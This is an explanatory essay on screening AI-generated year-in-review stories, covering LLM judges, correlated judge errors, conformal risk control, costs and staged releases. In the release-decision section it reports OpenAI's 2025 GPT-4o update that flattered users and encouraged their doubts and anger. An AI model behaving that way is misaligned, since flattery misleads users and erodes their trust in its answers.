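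In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from physics that needs only a model's outputs. The method cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours rarer texts. After many such steps, it combines the results and corrects for the bias toward rarer texts. The researchers tested it on a tiny model trained on children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read. With about 400 million tokens (words or parts of words), they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could with the same amount of text.

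Many of the least readable stories were nonsense that repeated the same syllable dozens of times. A producer could catch these with a simple check for repetition, so the method can be useful even if its probability estimates are rough. For the rarest outputs, some estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the number of steps.

Dorman and colleagues' method also needs a score that rises gradually as a text gets closer to failing. Readability works well, but the result of a yes-or-no rule, such as whether a story names the listener's child, doesn't change until the failure happens. For an insult, a judge could perhaps grade hostility from 0 to 100, but the producer would then have to check that high scores lead to insults.

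### Using these methods on a batch

Extrapolation assumes that the test inputs resemble those in the release, which is easier to ensure for a recap than for a chatbot. But Spotify's prompts included the stories already written for a listener, so the full input for a later story didn't exist until the system had written the earlier ones.

The size of the batch is a bigger obstacle. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for releases up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. A producer releasing 1.4 billion stories would have to test 1.4 million inputs to stay within that range. Generating 100 stories from each input would have taken Spotify's system almost ten hours, and someone would still have to grade all 140 million stories.

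Methods that study one input at a time can't cover a whole batch either. At 500 samples for each of 1.4 billion inputs, generation alone would take Spotify's system about five and a half years. A producer could instead apply these methods to a random selection of inputs to estimate the average failure rate, or to a few kinds of user data that it already suspects of causing failures.

An input's failure probability matters less once the system has written the stories, because each story is already either a failure or acceptable, and the producer needs to know which ones to withhold. A forecast of 81,000 failures doesn't identify any of them. It can indicate which stories to read first, but a person or an automated system still has to read them.

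The methods are therefore most useful before generation, when the producer can still change the prompt, the model or the data. In the example where obscene song titles cause most of the failures, suppose a new prompt would cut the failure rate for those inputs from 4% to 2%. By the calculation Kaur used to compare two versions of a system, a test on these inputs alone would need about 900 outputs from each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A random sample of the whole batch would need about 1.2 million from each. The producer should also test some ordinary inputs, in case the new prompt causes failures elsewhere.

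Finding a risky kind of data may be more useful than estimating its failure rate exactly. If obscene titles cause the problem, the producer can leave them out of the prompt or give fixed text to listeners who have them in their data. In the example, either change would remove four-fifths of the expected failures.

A producer can also check a forecast against its own data before relying on it. It could fit the line to 1,000 inputs, forecast the highest failure probability among 50,000 others, and then generate summaries repeatedly from those 50,000 to see how close the forecast was. A moderate failure, such as a wrong artist count, would suit this check because a program can compare the number with the listening log. An accurate forecast would not prove that the method also works for insults, which may appear in summaries for a different and much smaller group of listeners.

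## Screening every output and replacing the ones that fail

Estimating the failure rate doesn't keep any particular failure away from users. To do that, the producer has to put every output through a series of gates before release:

1. Leave out the data, and occasionally the users, that are likely to cause failures.
2. Limit what the model can write.
3. Check names and numbers with ordinary code.
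4. Have a judge grade every output.
5. Send a small share of the outputs to people.
6. Show a fallback in place of anything that fails.

Prevention comes first because a failure that never occurs can't slip past a judge.

### Keeping risky data out of the prompt

When a producer searches its users' records for risky data, the narrowest exclusion rule that works is usually best. If one of a listener's 300 song titles contains a slur, a program can delete that title from the prompt and keep the other 299. If the program excluded the listener instead, they would get no summary at all.

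Broad rules can also be unfair. Fable could have prevented insults about disability by giving fixed text to everyone who read books on the subject, but those readers would have had a worse product because the app's humour was badly designed. Dropping the roast for everyone would have been fairer.

Some days that are risky to write about can't be identified from the data. Spotify's engineers mention, as a happy surprise, a Biggest Music Listening Day that turned out to be the listener's wedding day. The rule only counted minutes, so it could just as easily have picked the day of a funeral. A producer can't exclude these days, but it can ask for a neutral tone whenever a day stands out only for the amount of listening.

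### Limiting what the model can write

The model can write a template such as "You met [number] new artists on [date]", and a program can fill the gaps from the database. The model then can't get the number wrong, although errors in the database can still make it wrong. This restricts the facts but not the style, which matters because Spotify's stories became duller as the number of instructions grew.

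A stricter design has the model choose from sentences that people have approved. Someone can read 200 sentences in an afternoon, but there are nearly 8 million possible stories made of three of them, too many for anyone to read. A line about dancing all night is harmless on its own but not after one about songs of mourning. YouTube's fixed list of personality types avoids this problem, though millions of people get the same result.

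### Checking facts with code

A program can pull every number, date and artist's name out of a finished story and look each one up. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. It can't reliably check phrases such as "dozens of songs" or "twice your usual", so the producer has to ban them or leave them to the judge.

The program also needs to check each summary against a more reliable source than the prompt. Recounting new artists from the raw log, using the listener's local time, could have caught Spotify's time-zone error.

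### Judging the whole batch

Suppose 0.1% of the Archive's 1.4 billion outputs are still failures. The judge has the same assumed error rates as before, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, but it now grades every output, and the system withholds any that the judge flags.

| | Withheld | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1.26 million | 140,000 | 1.4 million |
| Acceptable outputs | 14.0 million | 1,384.6 million | 1,398.6 million |
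| Total | 15.2 million | 1,384.8 million | 1,400 million |

The system withholds about 1.1% of the batch, and the failure rate among the outputs users see falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900. False alarms made this judge nearly useless for measuring the failure rate, but they are much less harmful here because each one only replaces a good story with a plain one.

This still leaves too many failures to meet the illustrative caps. If all 140,000 remaining failures were moderate, they would exceed the cap of 100,000. To meet the cap of 1,000 serious failures, the batch could contain no more than 10,000 of them before screening.

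Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of outputs that any gate must withhold. If the failure rate is *μ* and the target for released outputs is *α*, that share is

(*μ* − *α*) ÷ (1 − *α*).

Even a perfect judge would have to withhold 0.093% of the batch, or 1.3 million outputs, to cut the failure rate from 0.1% to one in 14,000, the illustrative rate for moderate failures. The judge in the example withholds almost twelve times as many and still misses the target. Some of the tasks Kotte tested would require withholding a much larger share than recaps do. One model had a 24% error rate when picking out names in news text, so meeting a 10% target would have meant withholding at least 15.6% of its answers.

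### What the user sees instead

If the judge flagged stories at random, about 15 million listeners would have at least one of their four stories replaced, and only about five people would lose all four. Real flags will cluster, so someone whose favourite songs have explicit titles might lose every story. The producer should compare the share of stories it withholds across languages, genres and other groups, because screening could keep failures rare by giving one group only fixed text.

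The fallback needs checking too. Its wording is easy to check because people can read every version, but the numbers inserted into it are more likely to be wrong. After the time-zone bug, "You discovered 31 new artists on 15 March" would have been as wrong in fixed text as in a witty story. Leaving out that day's story is sometimes safer, and few Archive listeners would have noticed a missing one, since they got *up to* five.

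A sensible limit is one retry, then the fallback. A retry is reasonable because most withheld stories were acceptable anyway. But when an input always produces a bad story, each retry is another chance for the judge to miss the failure. If the judge missed 10% of failures, independently on each attempt, a bad story would get through within five more attempts 41% of the time.

Withholding one story can also leave problems in the others. Spotify's prompts included a listener's earlier stories, so a later story might refer to a day that no longer appears or repeat the error that got the earlier one removed. After withholding a story, the system should judge the listener's other stories again.

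### Where to set the threshold

Many judges can give a risk score instead of a yes or no, and the producer decides how high a score an output may have. Let *r* be the chance that an output is a failure, *F* the cost of delivering a failure, and *W* the cost of a needless fallback. Withholding is the cheaper choice when *r* × *F* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *W*, which means when

*r* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *F*).

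Kotte traces the general idea of withholding answers above a certain level of risk to work by Chow in 1970. If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless fallback, the fallback is the better choice when the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, so almost any specific reason for suspicion would justify it. For a flat joke that is 20 times as bad as a needless fallback, the threshold is 4.8%.

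*W* is larger in chat because the user asked a question and may need the answer. Suppose a needless refusal is 50 times as bad as a needless fallback, while a failure is equally bad in both products. The chatbot's threshold is then 50 ÷ 1,050, or 4.8%, compared with 0.1% for the recap. An output with a 2% chance of being a failure should therefore be sent in chat but replaced in a recap. *F* is also lower in chat for failures that users can correct, which raises the chatbot's threshold further.

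These formulas work only if a model's confidence scores match how often it is right, and language models' scores often don't. The models Kotte tested reported average confidence between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ran from 3% to 80% depending on the task. A producer therefore has to label outputs at each score and count the failures. For a threshold of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 labeled outputs with no failures at every score it wants to accept.

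The judge in the example withholds about 11 acceptable stories for every failure it catches, so it is worth running if a failure is more than 11 times as bad as withholding an acceptable story. Suppose a more cautious setting would raise its sensitivity to 95% and its false-positive rate to 3%. It would catch another 70,000 failures and withhold another 28 million acceptable stories, or 400 for each extra failure. That seems worthwhile for catching racist insults but not wrong artist counts, so the judge's questions should have a separate threshold for each severity class.

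### Adding a second judge

If a second judge also catches 90% of failures, and its misses are independent of the first judge's, only 14,000 of the 140,000 remaining failures get past both. If it catches half of what the first judge missed, 70,000 do. In either case, the system withholds up to an additional 14 million acceptable stories, because a rejection by either judge is enough to withhold a story.

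Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the failures:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if two equally good judges miss exactly the same failures. With a miss rate of 10% each, the formula gives these results:

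| Correlation between misses | Failures that both judges miss | Failures left in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 14,000 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 46,000 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 63,000 |
| 0.44 | 5% | 70,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 140,000 |

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million test cases.

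Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one forgot that the angle between them could be zero as well as 180 degrees. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the shared failures.

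Supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small program and concluded that engineers should stop assuming that versions fail independently when they calculate reliability. It did not rule out using several versions. The same caution applies to a recount of new artists, because a second engineer could easily use the server's date too.

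Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from overlapping data by similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. This is a problem for a producer who trains a small model on a large one's stories and then uses a model closely related to the large one to grade them.

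*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the design-effect formula used earlier for clustered samples, the nine votes were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason before answering, as Spotify did, raised the correlation to 0.46.

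People disagree on the answers to many of Kohli's questions, and the correlation covers every kind of error, so it may not apply to missed failures in a recap. Gorbett and colleagues looked only at false claims that models accepted as true, which is closer to a missed failure. They found a correlation of 0.25 between the models' answers. A correlation of that size would leave 46,000 failures in the example, about three times as many as if the models erred independently.

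Using a second judge from another company helps only a little. In Kohli's test, the average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different companies and about 0.44 between judges from the same company, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal states instead of their answers, pairing different model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one version of the test, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each judge mattered at least as much as the difference between them.

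A third or fourth judge may add less than the pairwise figures suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, although the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, but it makes sense that the rate was higher than predicted, since some problems are beyond every current model.

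A producer can measure the overlap directly by giving both judges the same 300 known failures and counting the ones that both miss. If there are none, the upper bound is 1%, or 14,000 failures in the batch. If there are 15, the best estimate is 70,000. This works because a test can measure a rate of one in a hundred. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low rates that life-critical systems need, and the illustrative cap on critical failures is about that low.

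Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels. It asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "this story mocks the listener" and "this story does not mock the listener". A model that accepts both has made a mistake. After the models' bias towards answering yes was removed, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. It can't catch a model that is wrong about both claims, because those answers don't contradict each other.

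I would therefore add a different kind of check before adding another judge. A program with access to the raw log might catch a story about the wrong day, which two judges that read the same prompt will both miss. Preventing failures is better still. If excluding risky data halves the failure rate to 0.05%, a single judge leaves 70,000 failures, as many as the two overlapping judges do, without the extra 14 million fallbacks.

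### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose the threshold so that the average harm stays below a target, whatever model or judge the producer uses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from *n* labelled examples and a setting *λ* that makes the system more cautious as it rises. For a recap, the loss on an output is 1 if it is a failure that the gate releases, and 0 otherwise. The rule is to choose the least cautious setting at which

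[*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)] × *R*(*λ*) + *B* ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *R*(*λ*) is the average loss on the labelled outputs, *B* is the largest possible loss (here 1) and *α* is the target. If *k* labelled failures get through, the left-hand side is just (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1).

Suppose a smaller product has a failure rate of about 1%, and its producer wants released failures to make up at most 0.5% of all outputs. People label 1,999 outputs, and the judge scores the risk of each one from 0 to 100.

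| Withhold outputs scoring above | Failures released | (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 0.85% | 1.21% |
| 60 | 11 | 0.60% | 0.91% |
| 40 | 9 | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.25% | 0.46% |

The rule selects 40 because it is the least cautious setting that meets the target. The extra 1 in *k* + 1 covers the worst case, in which the next, unlabelled output is a failure that gets through. If the outputs were drawn at random from the batch, the unlabelled one is no more likely to be bad than any other, so the average over all of them limits its expected loss.

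The proof needs two conditions. First, more caution must never increase the loss, which holds for a recap as long as the fallback is safe. Second, the labelled and unlabelled outputs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Labelling a random sample of the finished batch guarantees this, but reusing labels from last year's batch does not. Kotte applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the new error rate was above the target, and the thresholds missed the target in 14 of them. Engineers who change the prompt and regenerate the batch therefore need new labels.

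The guarantee is also weaker than an upper bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that it holds on average over possible sets of labelled data as well as over the next case, so one unlucky set of labels can produce a threshold that lets too much through. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, aiming to miss 10% of the relevant tissue. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% but varied by more than a percentage point from split to split, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

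A producer that releases one batch a year may prefer the last column of the table, which gives a threshold of 20. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes this version, which uses the Clopper-Pearson bound. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Kotte starts with the most cautious setting, loosens it one step at a time and stops at the first setting that fails.

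*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) also warns that the controlled quantity is the share of *all* outputs that are released failures, not the failure rate among released outputs. The two are almost equal when a gate withholds 1% of a batch, but the rate among released outputs is twice as high when it withholds half. The share of all outputs is the right quantity for capping the number of people affected.

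The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines this problem for models that write database queries, where the labels may come from a lenient automatic check, which then determines the risk that the method reports. Similarly, if reviewers of personal summaries approve unkind jokes, the guarantee does not cover those jokes.

Very low targets require many labels. Even if no labelled failure gets through, 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) must be no greater than *α*, so *n* must be at least 1 ÷ *α* − 1. Under the illustrative caps, that means at least 13,999 labels for moderate failures and 1.4 million for serious ones. With 165,000 labels, the lowest possible target is about six in a million, and the method withholds every output if the target is set any lower.

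### Why an average can hide a group

Conformal risk control limits the average loss over the batch, but like any overall rate, that average can hide a small group that gets most of the failures.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) measured this effect with a related method that should include the right answer 90% of the time. It did so on average, but the rate was 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for those over 60, who had the highest risk of heart disease. Choosing a separate threshold for each group brought every group to 90%. The system then had to refer 71% of the oldest group to a clinician instead of 59%.

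The producer of a recap can also set a separate threshold for each language or story type, and give a listener who belongs to several groups the most cautious of their thresholds. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that the minimum number of labels applies to each group separately, and that a group with too few gets the most cautious setting regardless of what those labels are. With 50 languages and the limit for moderate failures, people would have to label about 700,000 outputs. Otherwise, speakers of the smaller languages would receive only fixed text, simply because too few of their stories had been labeled.

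### What judges and reviewers cost

Spotify judged only a sample of its stories to preserve the savings from its small model. Grading every story with its larger judges could have cost more than writing them. Prices have since fallen fast. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The table uses prices from OpenAI and from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, and assumes that each judgment takes 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens.

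| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | All 1.4 billion outputs | Sample of 165,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $210,000 | $25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December) | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1.6 million | $186 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.2 million | $495 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $8.4 million | $990 |

At Luna's price, catching 1.26 million failures would cost about 17 cents per failure. Asking four separate questions, with 300 tokens of reasoning for each, would raise the total cost to $1.4 million. Recaps also suit the lower prices that some providers charge when the answer isn't needed immediately. Google, for example, lists one model's input at half price for batch jobs.

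The older GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 and $6 per million tokens in June 2026, before OpenAI cut its price by 80% in July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). At June prices, the same job would have cost $2.2 million. Judging only a sample was easy to defend in 2025 but is much harder now, if the cheap judge is sensitive enough. A larger model can re-examine the stories that a cheap judge flags and restore the good ones, but it can't catch failures that the cheap judge passed.

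Human review would cost far more. At the assumed 30 seconds per story, reading just the 15.2 million withheld stories would take 127,000 hours, equivalent to about 800 people working full time for four weeks. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would cost $2.5 million.

This would also make the release slightly less safe. The system would already withhold those stories, so reviewers could only put them back. If they wrongly restored 5% of the true failures, 63,000 failures would return to the batch. In exchange, 14 million stories would be livelier, at about 18 cents each.

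Reviewers' time is better spent on outputs that the judge has passed. Besides reading the random sample to find what the judge misses, they can read every story in a narrow category where a failure would be serious, such as stories that seem to mention a child. If there are 10,000 of those, reading them all once takes 83 hours. It is also feasible to have a second person read each one.

### Serving the text that passed

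Screening works only if the listener receives the exact text that was screened. If the app generated a new story when the listener opened it, that story would be unscreened. If failures occur at random rather than always on the same inputs, regenerating the 1.385 billion outputs that passed would produce about 1.4 million new failures, and the screening would have achieved nothing.

Setting the model to always choose the most likely next word reduces the variation, but a software update or a change in the data can still alter the text. The safe approach is to store the output and deliver that copy, as Spotify did.

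A stored story may not have passed every gate. A producer could mark a story as ready only after it does, and save a digital fingerprint of the text with the verdict, so that the app shows the fallback if the text no longer matches the fingerprint. After the first run, Spotify's engineers searched for missing stories and inconsistent data and generated replacements. Replacements also need to go through the gates, as do translations and shortened versions for sharing. For example, cutting "You barely slept, and the playlist was perfect" to its first three words leaves a remark about someone's health.

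## Releasing in stages, stopping and repairing

Once every user has either a screened output or a fallback waiting, someone has to decide whether to release the batch. This release is harder to reverse than a chatbot update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, so later replies came from an older version. Someone who has opened a bad recap has already seen it, and may not get another until next year.

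### Who decides, and on what evidence

Spotify describes a formal procedure for its weekly app releases, with a full-time Release Manager and five conditions for each version. The version must contain all the intended changes and pass automated tests, no release-blocking bug may remain open, every team must approve, crash rates and similar measures must be below set limits, and testers must have played enough content on it. A typical release has three to five blocking bugs to fix. The engineers' account of the Archive mentions no equivalent list of conditions for the stories.

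At Google, launch coordination engineers from outside the product team audit a new product and approve the launch if they judge it safe, according to the company's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. Their role gives them an incentive to put reliability ahead of other concerns. A recap needs a similar reviewer from outside the team, because a product team will find it hard to cancel a feature it has worked on for months.

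The conditions in this table are a proposal for a recap, based on the methods described so far.

| Evidence the signer needs | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|
| A graded random sample of the final batch | The upper bound for minor or moderate failures is above the tolerable rate |
| A search of the whole batch for serious and critical failures | Someone confirms a critical failure, or a serious one whose cause is still unknown |
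| Records from the gates | An output has no verdict, or its text has changed since the check |
| A rehearsal of the off switch, the search and the fallback | Any of them fails |
| Written objections from reviewers | Nobody has answered one of them |

The last row is there because experienced people can notice a problem even when test results are good. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, expert testers had warned OpenAI that the GPT-4o update "felt slightly off". The company launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and none of its pre-release evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI has since promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, as other safety risks do, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

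### When the date cannot move

A year-in-review has a natural deadline. Google had an even firmer one for its website tracking Santa's journey on Christmas Eve, so its engineers built in several "Make-children-cry switches" to shut off parts of the site if the servers were overwhelmed. Google also advises teams to prepare for missing a date. For example, if a feature may not be ready for a keynote speech, someone should have a second set of slides for announcing that it will launch within days.

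Spotify had to launch audiobooks in some markets on a fixed date, with marketing events already booked. Engineers had included the code in several earlier versions of the app but kept it switched off for the public while they tested it internally. The release manager also moved another large feature to the following week.

A recap's producer can likewise keep the launch date without committing to the risky feature. The statistics appear on the promised day, and the stories appear with them only if they have met the conditions. The producer also needs a cut-off date for repairs. Spotify's generation took four days, so if checking takes another three, a fault found less than a week before launch leaves no time to regenerate and check everything. The team should agree in advance to show prewritten text in that case, or it may have to choose between a known fault and an empty screen the night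 before launch.

### Releasing to a few people first

Software companies call the first, small stage of a rollout a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If it handles 5% of the traffic, the whole service fails on 1% of requests. Engineers have to measure the old and new versions separately, because a rise of one percentage point in the overall failure rate could have other causes.

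The comparison should be between two groups at the same time. Comparing Monday's figures with Sunday's mixes the effect of the release with the effect of the weekend. The first group should also be a random sample of users, because a release that starts in one country can't reveal a fault in another country's language.

Google launches very few products to everyone at once. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. That is useful, but most incidents would still happen.

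If a recap's stories have already been written, the first stage of release is less informative than it is for new software, because the producer can inspect the text without showing it to anyone. The main benefit of that stage is that recipients know things the data leave out.

Suppose the first stage gives 14 million outputs to 1% of users, and one output in a million is a severe failure. That stage will contain about 14 severe failures, and the full batch about 1,400. If one affected user in 20 reports the failure, the producer can expect 0.7 reports from the first stage. The chance of receiving none is *e*⁻⁰·⁷, or about 50%.

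| Affected users who report | Expected reports at 1% of users | Chance of no report at 1% | Chance of no report by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2.8 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 87% | 25% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.03 | 97% | 76% |

A second stage is therefore valuable. If one in 20 failures is reported, a producer that pauses at 10% of users will almost certainly hear of the problem after about 140 people have received a severe failure, instead of 1,400. This assumes everyone opens their stories, and if only half do, the expected number of reports halves.

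### How few people report

A reporting rate of one in 20 may be optimistic. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023), a former Instagram consultant, told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of users surveyed by Instagram said they had had a negative experience in a given week, and that only 1% of those people reported the content. Many of those experiences were probably milder than a racist insult, which people may be more willing to report.

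Ratings of AI output are also scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant. They clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The wording of their next messages suggested they were unhappy with about 7% of turns, or some 2,500. Even if every click had been a complaint about one of those turns, the clicks would have covered only 8% of them. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of an AI tool that reviews research papers voted on 2.5% of its 27,587 comments and voted down 1.0%. Many of the other comments may have been good, so these figures don't show what share of failures users reported.

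A chatbot company can supplement its feedback buttons by reading users' next messages, as Nam and colleagues did. They found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as the buttons recorded. Recap users usually have nowhere to write a reply, so this method usually isn't available for recaps.

The design of the report button can make problems harder to report. Participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) readily chose thumbs down for an unhelpful answer, but when an answer seemed harmful, some skipped that button and searched the menus for a way to report the answer. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found in interviews that some users struggle to explain what went wrong. A recap could put a button on each story with choices such as "this is wrong", "this is private" and "this upset me". The button should attach the story's identifier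 automatically so that users don't have to describe or copy the text.

The people who read the reports also need instructions. Bejar recalls that in half of the cases teenagers on Facebook flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. A reviewer who checks only whether a story breaks a written rule would dismiss a complaint like Eric Meyer's.

Surveying recipients would reveal the more common harms. If one story in 1,000 upsets its recipient, 10,000 answers about randomly chosen stories would include about ten such cases, as long as upset people are as willing to answer as everyone else.

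### Why repeated looks need a different test

During a staged release, the team will want to check the complaints every few minutes so that it can stop early. Ordinary statistical tests don't account for these repeated checks, each of which is another chance of a false alarm. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks would produce at least one about 40% of the time. Checks on a growing set of data overlap, so the risk rises more slowly, but it keeps rising.

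Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, showed for Netflix how repeated testing can raise false alarms. They simulated 100 comparisons between two identical groups and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. One standard test raised false alarms in 64 of the comparisons, and another in 57. Their sequential test, which uses a stricter threshold to account for the repeated testing, raised none.

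Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a version for counts, which suits complaints. Suppose the producer gives generated stories to a random 1% of users and fixed text to another random 1%. If the stories cause no extra complaints, each complaint is equally likely to come from either group. After *a* complaints from the first group and *b* from the second, with *n* = *a* + *b*, the simplest form of the test calculates

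odds = 2ⁿ × *a*! × *b*! ÷ (*n* + 1)!,

where *a*! means *a* × (*a* − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1. The team stops the release if the odds reach 20. However often it looks, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. If all the complaints come from people with generated stories, the odds are 16 after seven complaints and 28 after eight, so the team stops at the eighth. An ordinary test used only once would need six. The two extra complaints are the cost of being able to look at any time.

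In one canary release at a large streaming company, this method took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices. The data arrived almost immediately because devices report automatically when a video starts playing, but they can't do the same when a summary insults the user.

Spotify's experiment platform uses a related method, group sequential tests, which examine the data at intervals instead of continuously, according to Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*. In a September 2026 post, Spotify warns that Bayesian statistics often don't prevent the false alarms that come from repeated testing, though many people expect them to. The default Bayesian method on almost every platform that offers one produces as many false alarms as repeated ordinary tests. Lindon and Malek's test is also Bayesian, but its stopping rule avoids this problem.

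Vaccine researchers use sequential tests to watch for rare side effects. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that they set a threshold before they start, which accounts for the planned number of looks at the data. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* compared illness after vaccination with the usual background rate every month. A new recap has no background rate of complaints, so its complaint rate needs to be compared with that of the group with fixed text.

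Late reports cause another difficulty. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests usually assume that earlier data won't change. If a user opens a story on Monday and complains on Thursday, Monday's failure count was too low. The team should leave a few days between stages if the launch date allows.

These tests suit frequent complaints, such as those about wrong counts. They are of little use for the 14 severe failures in the example, which would produce less than one report on average. The team doesn't need a test for a severe failure, because a person can read the reported story.

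The producer also needs a rule for moving to the next stage. Lindon and colleagues let a test end in acceptance once the largest plausible difference between the groups is below a tolerance set in advance. A similar rule for a recap would require enough outputs for an absence of reports to be meaningful. If one affected user in 20 reports a failure, about 84 million outputs, or 6% of the Archive, would have to reach users without any reports before the upper bound on the rate of serious failures fell to the illustrative limit. If only one in 100 reports, 30% of the Archive would have to reach users.

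### Two ways to launch a recap

Spotify and OpenAI made nearly opposite choices in December 2025. OpenAI launched its recap, Your Year with ChatGPT, on 22 December. According to Thurrott, it included awards based on how people had used the chatbot, and a personalised poem and image. It started in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI's help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, also lists some paid plans in India.

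| | Spotify's Archive | OpenAI's recap |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Before launch, for every eligible user | Mostly when the user opens it |
| Launch | Worldwide at one moment | Gradual, in selected countries |
| Settings required | None mentioned | Both memory settings on |
| After a fix | Team must find and replace stored stories | People who open it later get the new version |

Spotify's design let it sample, search and repair the stories before anyone saw them. It also gave listeners a shared event, which is part of Wrapped's appeal. But any failure the team had missed could reach a large audience within minutes, and Spotify had to generate stories for people who might never open them.

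OpenAI's recap opened only if users chose it from the home screen or asked ChatGPT for it, so those who weren't interested could ignore it. The company released it gradually and could improve the prompt before most people received it. The recap appeared as an ordinary conversation, so users could object to a mistake there.

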